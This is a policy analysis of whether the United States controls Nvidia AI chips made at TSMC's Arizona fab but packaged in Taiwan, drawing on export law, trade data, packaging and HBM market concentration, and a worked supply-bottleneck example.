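# Offshore chip packaging and the reach of US control over AI chips made in Arizona

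## How an AI chip is finished and what gives a government power over it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Its plant in Phoenix, Arizona, makes silicon for Nvidia, the American company that designs the processors on which most large AI systems run. The plant does front-end fabrication, the making of circuits on silicon wafers. Other plants must then cut each wafer into dies (one chip's worth of silicon each), join the dies to memory, test the result and build it into a server. Plants in Asia have done most of this work for Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia announced the first Phoenix wafer for its Blackwell processors in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, but the trade magazine I-Connect007 reported in late 2025 that such wafers were still going to Taiwan for packaging.

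The US government cares where this work happens because it wants American companies to have a secure supply of chips and wants a say in who else gets them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chipmaking in the United States, mainly serves the goal of secure supply. A fab on American soil also seemed to offer more control over the AI chips that other countries want to buy. Whether it can do so while the chips leave the country unfinished depends on what happens to them after the fab and on what kind of control a government wants.

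### From wafer to rack

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed an audience in Taipei a short film about how a Blackwell accelerator, a processor built for AI calculations, is made. The film, transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), is publicity meant to thank Taiwanese suppliers, but it names the firms responsible for almost every step.

Production starts with a blank 12-inch wafer. Over hundreds of steps, TSMC's machines lay down material and pattern it with ultraviolet light to build transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. A Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, according to *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a set of Nvidia slides (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). They do not fit on one die because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time, known as the reticle limit. The previous generation's dies, at 814 square millimetres,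 had already roughly reached that limit. Nvidia therefore builds each Blackwell processor from two dies with a combined area of more than 1,600 square millimetres.

Next, test equipment touches fine probes to the contacts of each die to check whether its circuits work, and a cutting machine dices the wafer into separate dies. Only the working dies go on to packaging, because one bad die in a finished package would also waste a good die and a great deal of expensive memory.

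The memory comes from other factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with tiny vertical wires running through it. The stack sits beside the processor, where data can move over many more parallel channels than ordinary memory allows. If data arrives too slowly, an AI chip sits idle however quickly it can calculate. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, and that SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97% of HBM production.

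Advanced packaging joins several processor dies and memory stacks so closely that they work as one chip. TSMC's process for AI chips is called CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, after the order of its steps. According to Noor, Kottur and colleagues in *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023), the packager first bonds the dies to an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries data between them. The packager then attaches the interposer to a substrate, a base that connects the whole assembly to the outside. In Nvidia's film, a single interposer wafer takes 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks, enough for sixteen accelerators with two compute dies and eight memory stacks each. TechInsights, in *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), found the same combination when it took apart an accelerator from a Supermicro server,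 which had two dies of nearly the maximum size and eight SK Hynix stacks. The connection between the two dies carries 10 terabytes a second, enough for them to behave as one processor.

According to the film, TSMC shares the CoWoS work with SPIL and Amkor, two outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies, which package and test chips made by other firms. Another OSAT company, KYEC, stress-tests the packaged chips by running them for several hours in ovens at 125 degrees Celsius, so that weak ones fail before they reach a customer's data centre.

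The accelerator works when it leaves KYEC, but it still has to be built into a computer. At Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, robots place more than 10,000 components on a circuit board that holds two Blackwell accelerators and one Grace CPU, Nvidia's general-purpose processor. Two of these boards go into a compute tray with cooling blocks and network cards. A rack holds eighteen compute trays, nine trays of switching chips and about 5,000 copper cables, and the switches let all 72 accelerators exchange data directly. The finished rack weighs 1,800 kilograms and contains 1.2 million components. Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Dell and several other firms assemble these racks.

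A bare die cannot compute because it has no power supply and no path for signals until someone connects it to a package. As the trade association IPC said in Food Logistics' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Will Remain Vulnerable Without Advanced Packaging Capabilities*, chips "can't function on their own". A tester's probes can power the circuits, but only briefly. A Blackwell die is also only half of a processor and lacks the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that would supply it with data. It is still valuable to a buyer who has the right kind of packaging line and a stock of HBM, but very few buyers have either. A finished accelerator, by contrast, is useful to anyone who can put it in a server. The risk that a chip will reach an unauthorized buyer therefore grows as it moves through production, while the number of firms that can block its completion falls to zero.

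### Why governments try to control AI through chips

AI systems also depend on data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments find these hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the standard case for controlling chips instead. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, and the paper gives the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object, and while one user is using its computing power, nobody else can use that same power.

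Their argument rests on four properties of AI chips. Large collections of them are detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a correspondingly large building. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever possesses one can keep other people from using it, for instance by unplugging it. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, few firms make them. TSMC fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors of this type.

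Later writers have extended the argument beyond the fab. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose that an international agreement on AI should track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. They think this is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging sites and HBM makers, and because the parties could stop production in the worst case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise proposes monitoring memory production, die fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve the industry's concentration and let chipmaking equipment go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. By that reasoning, a new fab in Arizona adds a site to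 monitor, but in a country that would do at least some of the monitoring itself.

These proposals assume cooperation between governments. Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions that the United States would face if it tried to direct a packaging plant in Taiwan or a memory plant in South Korea. Their paper is good evidence that someone could monitor the supply chain, but much weaker evidence that the United States could do so alone.

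The four properties also do not work equally well once chips have been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and owners it could not identify. Sastry and colleagues also concede that operators can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, that better algorithms may let developers do more with fewer chips, and that export controls may push China to build its own supply chain.

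The US government's main legal instrument is the export licence, which is permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Such controls predate the AI boom. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes rules that required government review before computers above certain performance thresholds could be exported to particular countries and users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter whose product requires a licence must apply before shipping, and BIS can approve or refuse the application. By February 2026, Grunewald and Akula note, the Trump administration had decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, an accelerator from the generation before Blackwell.

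A licence decision takes effect at the moment of sale, but a chip can later be diverted, meaning passed to a buyer or country not authorised to have it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip after the sale and to notice diversion, but don't provide a way to do either.

### Jurisdiction, custody and the power to withhold

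"Leverage" over chips can mean different things. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use an economic network for coercion if it has effective jurisdiction over the network's central points and the right institutions at home. It can then gather information from those points, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to them, which they call the chokepoint effect. With AI chips, one country may have authority over a plant in another, so it helps to consider jurisdiction separately from other kinds of leverage.

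Legal jurisdiction is a state's authority to forbid, license or punish a transaction in a good. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a study of data centres outside the United States, sets out two common grounds for it. A state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, and it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The study also warns that claiming jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily give a government control of it.

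The United States has legal jurisdiction over sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but little other power over those chips. In 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that extends licence requirements to advanced chips sold to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located, as reported in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. If a Chinese firm's subsidiary has already installed an accelerator in Malaysia, the United States can declare the sale unlawful and punish a seller within its reach. But it cannot send an inspector to the site without Malaysia's consent, and it is too late to stop anyone from making the chip. Enforcement was inconsistent before the guidance, when the authorities did not always trace chips to the buyer's parent company, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms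 buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

Physical custody is the presence of a good on a state's territory, where officials can count, inspect or seize it. In the example just given, Malaysia has custody but cannot halt production of Blackwell chips. Custody usually brings some jurisdiction, because states have authority over their own territory, but a state may lack a law that lets it use its position. Japan is a partial example. Japanese firms make equipment that the Chinese memory maker CXMT wants, and the government could physically stop a shipment at the port. But Grunewald and Akula observe that Japanese regulation does not provide the sweeping power, which the United States claims, to restrict exports to specific companies.

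American custody of a wafer made in Phoenix also ends when the wafer leaves the country. An official who counted wafers in Phoenix would learn how many accelerators they might yield, but would need figures from the packaging and test plants to learn how many were finished and who received them.

Withholding power is the ability to stop finished chips from being made by refusing an input or a production step. South Korea has a good deal of it. If its government stopped SK Hynix and Samsung from exporting HBM, Nvidia would have to turn to Micron for memory and would finish far fewer accelerators. South Korea would still have no custody of those accelerators and no evident legal say in where they went. Companies can have this power too, and one state may hold it against another. Taiwan could in principle refuse to package American wafers, which would leave the Arizona fab making dies that nobody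 could use.

The harm done by a refusal to supply depends on market share and, according to Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, on the cost of switching to another supplier, the size of inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity. The American controls on HBM show why inventories matter, because Huawei could keep drawing on its stockpile after the United States cut off the supply. The US government announced the controls in December 2024 after months of signals, and they took effect only later. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and other Chinese companies had by then bought about 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung, enough for Huawei to make some 1.6 million of its own AI chips.

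### Three claims about a fab in Arizona

The first claim is that a fab on US soil gives the United States control over the chips it makes. This is more often assumed than argued. *Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, comes close to making the claim. It suggests that protecting American technology and bringing chipmaking home could bolster US control over "the physical fabs" that produce advanced chips. But control over a fab is not quite control over where its chips end up, and the brief's case for reshoring concerns the risk to America's own supply. *Sovereign AI* (2025) goes further and counts ownership of chip fabrication as part of true AI sovereignty. But it does so by definition, and the definition fits Arizona awkwardly because a Taiwanese company owns the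 fab there.

The claim that control is lost when chips are finished abroad has had louder advocates, from both political parties. Laurie Locascio directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which administered the CHIPS subsidies under President Biden. In her November 2023 speech, *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program Announcement at Morgan State University*, she said that making chips in America and shipping them overseas for packaging creates supply chain and national security risks "we cannot accept". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argued in *Back-end Semiconductor Packaging In the CHIPS & Science Act* that the law would not fulfil the intent of Congress unless it dealt with packaging. In an interview with I-Connect007, the packaging analyst Jan Vardaman asked what the point was of spending $52 billion on fabs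 if the chips were just going back to Asia. She also noted that a packaging plant would not fully solve the problem, because Intel's planned assembly work in New Mexico would still use substrates from overseas.

Nearly all of these warnings are about the United States being cut off from supply. Noor and colleagues, who put the US share of advanced packaging at 3%, worry about a conflict over Taiwan and about the security of chips that pass through foreign plants. This is a serious argument that others could withhold supply from the United States, but it does not show that Washington loses its say over who buys the finished accelerators. Showing that would require evidence that chips are diverted more easily from foreign packaging plants than from American ones, or that foreign governments obstruct US rules.

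The third claim is that legal control never depended on where the fab stood. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes this position in its guidance, *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, which says that American items overseas, and items produced overseas with US-origin components or US technology, may still be subject to the EAR. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, dates the rule covering foreign goods made with American technology to 1959. He says it was used narrowly for decades, mostly for military goods and satellites, before the first Trump administration widened it in 2020 to cover ordinary commercial products. If BIS is right, an accelerator made wholly in Taiwan and one whose production started in Phoenix may both need the same licence, and the Phoenix fab adds little to the jurisdiction the US already had.

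Teter accepts that the government claims this authority but doubts that it is entitled to all of it. He argues that the broadest versions of the rule probably violate international law, or soon will, and may exceed what Congress authorised in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Part of his evidence is that the United States agreed to limit one expansion in return for economic concessions, which makes that expansion hard to defend as a security measure. A successful challenge would give the fab's location more legal weight than it has now, because a wafer exported from Phoenix is subject to American law simply by leaving American territory. But territorial jurisdiction alone does not cover the accelerator that leaves the packaging plant in Taiwan.

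## Company and trade records on where Arizona wafers go

The importance of an Arizona wafer's legal status depends on how many wafers leave the country, what is on them and where the finished chips end up. TSMC and Nvidia have disclosed some of this information. Journalists in Taiwan and the United States have reported more, often by relaying one another's reports, but the companies have not disclosed most of the volumes.

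### The flight to Taiwan

On TSMC's earnings call of 16 October 2025, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company intended to build two advanced packaging fabs in Arizona. He said it was also working with a large OSAT company that had already broken ground in the state and was on an earlier schedule (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). Wei did not name the partner, but it was almost certainly Amkor, the only other firm that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* mentioned as building advanced packaging plants in the US.

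None of these plants existed yet when Jensen Huang came to Phoenix the next day to sign the first Blackwell wafer made on American soil. NVIDIA presented the wafer as a sign that Blackwell had reached volume production, and said that the work "onshores the AI technology stack". Ray Chuang, the head of TSMC Arizona, spoke of the first US-made Blackwell chip. The announcement listed the steps between the wafer and a working AI chip as layering, patterning, etching and dicing. The first three are front-end steps, and dicing is the last step before packaging. The list ends at about the point where the silicon had to leave the country, and the announcement mentions neither packaging nor Taiwan.

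Tom's Hardware reported that the dies had to go back to a TSMC plant in Taiwan to be made into accelerators. The plant would join them to HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, using CoWoS-L, a version of CoWoS in which small silicon bridges connect neighbouring dies. Tom's Hardware concluded that sending the dies to Taiwan made the chips more expensive and removed most of the strategic and political value of making them in Arizona, so that what remained was mainly symbolic.

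The Phoenix fab gives the United States a workforce that can make Blackwell silicon, and TSMC could store finished dies there until a packaging line somewhere else was ready. But if a blockade cut Taiwan off, Phoenix could not deliver a working Blackwell accelerator until a plant in another country took over the packaging.

Nine months later the route was the same. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, relayed a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that TSMC had made some of the first GB300 silicon in Phoenix and still had to send it to Taiwan for CoWoS. (Strictly, GB300 is Nvidia's name for a Grace CPU combined with B300 accelerators, which use an improved Blackwell design.) Earlier the same month, James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, also reported that crucial packaging steps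 for Blackwell remained offshore.

The two accounts of a "first" are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware presumed that the wafer Huang signed in October 2025 already carried B300 dies, but warned that nobody had confirmed this. If so, the July 2026 news was probably about the first dies in quantity. If not, the October wafer held an older Blackwell design, and the improved one reached Phoenix only in 2026. Nvidia's announcement names only the Blackwell family, so it doesn't show which design the wafer held. Either way, a claim of volume production in October 2025 is weak evidence of how many dies Phoenix shipped in the following months.

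The most recent evidence dates from the first week of December 2026, when TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's summary of New York Times coverage, *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC was planning local packaging plants and working with outside firms to fix the problem. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) adds that TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging fab during 2026 but has not said which chips it will handle or when.

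The newspapers' accounts are second-hand, but they agree with TSMC's own account of construction, since a plant in the early stages of building cannot package anything. So it is safe to say that TSMC was not yet packaging Blackwell chips in Arizona in December 2026. It is slightly less certain that every die went to Taiwan. CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), another summary of New York Times reporting, reports that TSMC does almost all advanced packaging, but Nvidia credits SPIL and Amkor with part of the CoWoS work in its own film, and Amkor also has plants in South Korea.

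### Apple and AMD chips from the same fab

Nvidia shares the Phoenix fab with customers whose chips are much easier to finish. Apple was the first, with its A16 Bionic phone processor, according to Techzine's *Nvidia and TSMC start production of Blackwell chips*. By late 2026, Apple expected to get more than 100 million chips from Arizona that year, for products including the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. GeekRadar notes that one device can contain several of these chips, and that Apple has not said what share of its total supply they make up.

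A phone processor such as the A16 has a single die of modest size and uses ordinary mobile memory, so it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS. SETN nevertheless reports that chips from the Arizona plant are normally sent back to Taiwan, and it makes no exception for Apple. Apple's dies thus appear to be flown there as Nvidia's are, but for a weaker reason. Established packaging lines for phone chips are in Asia, but Apple could move the work to another firm or country with some delay and expense. Nvidia has far fewer alternatives. Wei said in July 2026, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work. Blackwell dies from Phoenix have to compete with dies from Taiwan for that capacity.

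AMD has working silicon from Phoenix for its fifth-generation EPYC server processor, and the silicon has passed AMD's tests, but this does not show how much of it the fab produces. An EPYC processor contains several dies, but they sit on a conventional substrate and use memory modules plugged into the motherboard, so it does not need CoWoS packaging. Some of its silicon has to come from another fab, because AMD makes the input/output die on an older process and the only working fab in Phoenix makes 4-nanometre chips.

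GeekRadar's account of AMD's plans gives no packaging site for the Phoenix dies. They could be packaged in Taiwan or in Malaysia, where AMD has long packaged processors at a joint-venture plant in Penang. AMD's Instinct accelerators, which do use HBM and advanced packaging, are a separate product line, and validating EPYC in Phoenix does not mean that Instinct production has moved there.

These differences matter when politicians or companies cite the fab's total output. A hundred million Apple chips are good evidence that the plant works at scale, but none of them is an AI accelerator. The CoWoS problem applies to a small number of very large dies, which are also the main target of export controls.

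The age of its equipment also limits which chips Phoenix can make. Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, uses a 3-nanometre process, and TSMC plans to start volume production on such a process in Phoenix only in the second half of 2027. According to SETN, Taiwanese rules require overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. The rule gives the government in Taipei a modest power to withhold chips before packaging begins, since it can delay the newest designs from Phoenix but does not stop the fab from making older ones.

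### Memory, boards and racks

The memory for a Phoenix-made accelerator does not have to pass through the United States before packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their HBM in South Korea and can ship it straight to Taiwan. Micron, the American supplier, has made its HBM in Japan and Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron and SK Hynix were still building their US factories in late 2025.

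Choosing Micron, the American supplier, would therefore not give the United States physical custody of the memory. In a conflict over Taiwan, memory stacks in a Taichung warehouse would be equally hard to reach whether they belonged to Micron or SK Hynix. Choosing Micron might help in other ways, because Washington has more influence over a company based in Idaho than over one based in South Korea.

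After packaging and testing, the accelerators go to electronics manufacturers, which now build some servers in Texas. Saleem reports that Foxconn has built a manufacturing base for GB300 servers in Houston and that Wistron has set up a server assembly line in Dallas. The summary of James's article describes an American AI supply chain that "now starts and ends in the U.S." A Blackwell die could be made in Phoenix, shipped across the Pacific to be packaged with Korean memory, and shipped back to go into a rack in Houston.

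It is unclear whether many dies do so. No public record connects a particular Phoenix wafer to a particular Texan rack, and a server plant in Houston can also use accelerators whose silicon TSMC made in Taiwan. "Server assembly" can also mean very different amounts of work. A factory may mount thousands of components on bare circuit boards, as Foxconn's robots do in Nvidia's film, or it may receive finished boards from Asia and put them into racks with cables and cooling equipment. Saleem does not say how the Houston and Dallas plants divide this work with factories abroad.

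Taiwan remains a major assembly centre, and Mexico is another. Foxconn said in October 2024 that it was building a very large plant in Mexico for servers based on the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. Servers from either country reach American data centres as imports. Manufacturers can also sell them to customers elsewhere, so silicon made in Phoenix may never return to the United States.

The United States therefore has physical custody of the silicon at the start of this route and sometimes again at the end. US customs officers can inspect accelerators on their way to Houston or a finished server at the Mexican border, but not a server shipped from Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia. Assembly in Texas helps only with the accelerators sent there, and a rack built there for a foreign customer must leave the country again. But it leaves through an American port as a finished product that inspectors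 can count, which is more useful to them than a box of wafers.

### What import statistics record

US trade statistics are poorly suited to tracing silicon on its return to the United States. The Census Bureau compiles them from customs declarations, which classify goods by tariff code and country of origin. Computers fall under heading 8471 of the tariff schedule and integrated circuits under heading 8542. The ordinary subheadings separate laptops from other machines, for example, but do not single out AI servers. Nvidia's products can also enter as loose accelerators, populated circuit boards or complete racks, which do not all fall under the same code.

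The country of origin causes a bigger problem. Customs authorities normally assign it by where a product last underwent a substantial change, not by where its silicon was made. Suppose TSMC makes a die in Phoenix and packages it in Taiwan, and Foxconn builds the accelerator into a server in Mexico. The server would ordinarily appear in the statistics as a Mexican product, as would an otherwise identical server with silicon from a fab in Taiwan. A rise in server imports from Mexico or Taiwan between 2025 and 2026 would therefore not show whether Arizona supplied a tenth of the accelerators inside or none.

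Customs values do not help much either, because the Arizona die accounts for only a small part of a server's declared value. Memory makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, by Grunewald and Akula's estimate cited earlier, and the server's price also includes power supplies, networking equipment and several companies' margins. US export figures are no more useful, since a processed wafer and a finished processor can both come under heading 8542. An analyst who saw a surge in American chip exports to Taiwan would still have to find out whether it came from TSMC, another chipmaker or goods passing through a warehouse.

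Data on the chip industry's supplies show a similar gap between where companies are based and where production takes place. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, found in October 2026 that US chipmakers bought 95% of their equipment and materials from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan. Liang and Wang (2026), in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, report that only 68% of all the equipment and materials were made or assembled there. The difference is about $7 billion a year, out of purchases of about $27 billion. These figures cover what goes into a fab, so they do not measure where Arizona's wafers go, but they give an idea of how large an error can result from treating a supplier's headquarters as the place of production.

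### How many wafers, and for whom?

Handel Jones, who runs the market research firm International Business Strategies, gave the New York Times an estimate of about 30,000 wafers a month for the Arizona plant's capacity on its 4-nanometre process. SETN reports that he compared this with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan and put Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's global supply. Those percentages are Arizona's output divided by Taiwan's, so Arizona's share of the combined total would be slightly lower. The comparison is also by number of wafers, although some carry newer and more capable designs than others.

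Apple must take a good part of this capacity. If its dies average 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, a 12-inch wafer (about 70,700 square millimetres) could hold at most 707 of them, and fewer after excluding the curved edge and defective dies. A hundred million chips a year would then require at least 140,000 wafers, or almost 12,000 a month, which is about two fifths of Jones's figure. The true number could be lower if many of the chips are small ones for watches. Still, the estimate suggests that Nvidia and AMD get only part of the fab's output.

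Nvidia's share could be almost any part of what is left. At the October 2025 ceremony, David Keller, the head of TSMC North America, said that thousands of Blackwell chips would come off the Arizona line, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona celebrates Blackwell production with NVIDIA CEO*. Thousands of chips is a small number for this industry. Ten thousand accelerators need 20,000 working dies of a little over 800 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for fewer than 88 dies. If edge losses and defects left only 44 usable dies per wafer, TSMC would need about 450 wafers, or 1.5% of what Jones thinks the plant can make in a month.

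Keller may well have been speaking loosely, and production has had more than a year to grow since then. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes the first fab in July 2026 as ramping up production and contributing to profits. Both statements are consistent with either a token supply of Blackwell silicon or a large one, so it is unclear how much power the fab gives the United States to withhold chips. If Washington stopped every wafer from leaving Phoenix, TSMC would lose at most about a tenth of its advanced output, by Jones's estimate. Nvidia's loss might be much smaller, and TSMC could replace some of it by giving Nvidia more wafers in Taiwan at other customers' expense.

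TSMC's quarterly figures cannot narrow the range, because the company breaks down revenue by technology and product type. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC reported that its 5-nanometre family, which includes the 4-nanometre process, brought in 33% of wafer revenue. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and server processors, accounted for 66% of total revenue. Neither figure separates Phoenix's output from Taiwan's or shows which packaging plant each customer's wafers went to.

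TSMC, a company in Taiwan, evidently has a good part of the information that the trade statistics lack, and its managers know much more than they publish. On the same call, an analyst asked Wei whether customers might be ordering chips that would sit unused for lack of data centres or electricity. He replied that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure that its chips do not end up in inventory. The company does this to avoid building too many fabs. Wei did not claim that it tracks individual accelerators or shares what it learns with the US government.

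## Market data on who can withhold packaging and memory

Stopping dies from leaving Phoenix would reduce the supply of AI chips only if packaging plants had enough capacity and memory to use those dies. The power to withhold supply therefore depends on which step limits production and who controls it. Most of the figures come from market research firms, which have to estimate what the companies do not disclose.

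### How few suppliers there are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage of AI production is, from refined minerals to the use of finished models. The paper uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers. Akimitsu squares each supplier's market share, expressed as a fraction, then adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring makes large suppliers count for much more than small ones, so in a market split 90% to 10% between two firms, the larger contributes 8,100 points and the smaller 100.

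The use of AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, so neither counts as highly concentrated. HBM scores 4,174, and its top firm holds about 57% of the market. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. Among the chipmaking steps that Akimitsu scores, only extreme ultraviolet lithography ranks higher, since ASML has no competitor there. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 2.4 for HBM and 1.2 for packaging.

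Akimitsu squares only the market shares of suppliers named individually in the underlying data. Other suppliers count towards the size of the market but add nothing to the score, so the score is a lower bound. This hardly matters for packaging, because even if a single firm held the whole remaining tenth of the market, the score would rise only to 8,200.

The 90% share, an estimate for 2025 by the research firm TrendForce, is less certain. 愛傳媒's *AI命脈掌握在台灣！《紐時》揭台積電先進封裝獨霸95％ 美對台依賴達空前* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting, puts TSMC's share at about 95%, which would give an index above 9,000. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators due to ship in 2027, which would give about 7,400. These figures cover different years and slightly different markets, but TSMC is close to a monopolist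 in all of them.

For HBM, Akimitsu gives only the top firm's share, but there are just three suppliers, and shares of 57%, 22% and 21% produce an index of exactly 4,174. The market has since become more even. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the shares total 101%). The same formula now gives an index of about 3,900.

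That might encourage a buyer negotiating over prices, but it means much less for a government's power to cut off supply, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both subject to South Korean law. Counted as one supplier, they hold more than 80% of the market, and the index rises to about 7,100. South Korea's power to cut off supply doesn't depend on which company is ahead. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, the bank UBS expects Samsung to have 41% of HBM shipments in 2027, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39%, which would still give South Korea 80%.

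### Where the packaging lines are

Taiwan's share of packaging is larger than TSMC's because some of TSMC's competitors are also there. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists seven "advanced backend fabs", its name for packaging plants, all with addresses in Taiwan. In November 2026, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that TSMC's CoWoS lines were full and that the company was prioritizing AI accelerators. Designers of server processors were therefore taking their orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, which offer similar processes. ASE and SPIL, which belong to the same Taiwanese group, are expected to have more of this capacity than Amkor in 2027 for the first time. Customers who leave TSMC for another packager may still have their chips packaged in Taiwan.

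No one has published an exact breakdown of capacity by territory. DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 implies that plants in Taiwan will package at least 85% of high-end accelerators, provided TSMC has no packaging lines running elsewhere by then. ASE and SPIL would add to that share.

TSMC had capacity for an estimated 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), citing the Taiwanese site TechNews. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a figure of at least 200,000 a month in 2027 but attributes it to market chatter. These are interposer wafers, each with room for sixteen Blackwell accelerators, so they can't be compared one for one with the processor wafers that leave Phoenix.

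Demand is growing at least as fast. Morgan Stanley, cited in 半导体行业观察's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, expects the main customers to need 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027. Nvidia would take 780,000 of these in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2027. Even if TSMC processed 200,000 wafers a month throughout 2027, its total of 2.4 million would be about a tenth less than the forecast demand.

Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. In June 2025, DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely, partly because it expected US export restrictions to reduce sales of accelerators to China. By July 2026, TSMC's chief executive was calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was also short of capacity for its two newest generations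 of processor wafers.

### A worked example

It is easier to see who could stop production by working through a simple case with invented numbers. As with Blackwell, each finished chip needs two dies, eight HBM stacks and one slot on a packaging line. Monthly output is then:

finished chips = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2), (packaging slots) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

In a normal month there are 10,000 dies, 4,000 packaging slots and 48,000 HBM stacks. The dies would be enough for 5,000 chips and the memory for 6,000, but the packaging lines can finish only 4,000.

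| Invented case | Dies ÷ 2 | Packaging slots | HBM stacks ÷ 8 | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 5,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Arizona withholds 2,000 dies | 4,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Arizona withholds 3,000 dies | 3,500 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 3,500 |
| Packaging grows to 5,500 slots | 5,000 | 5,500 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
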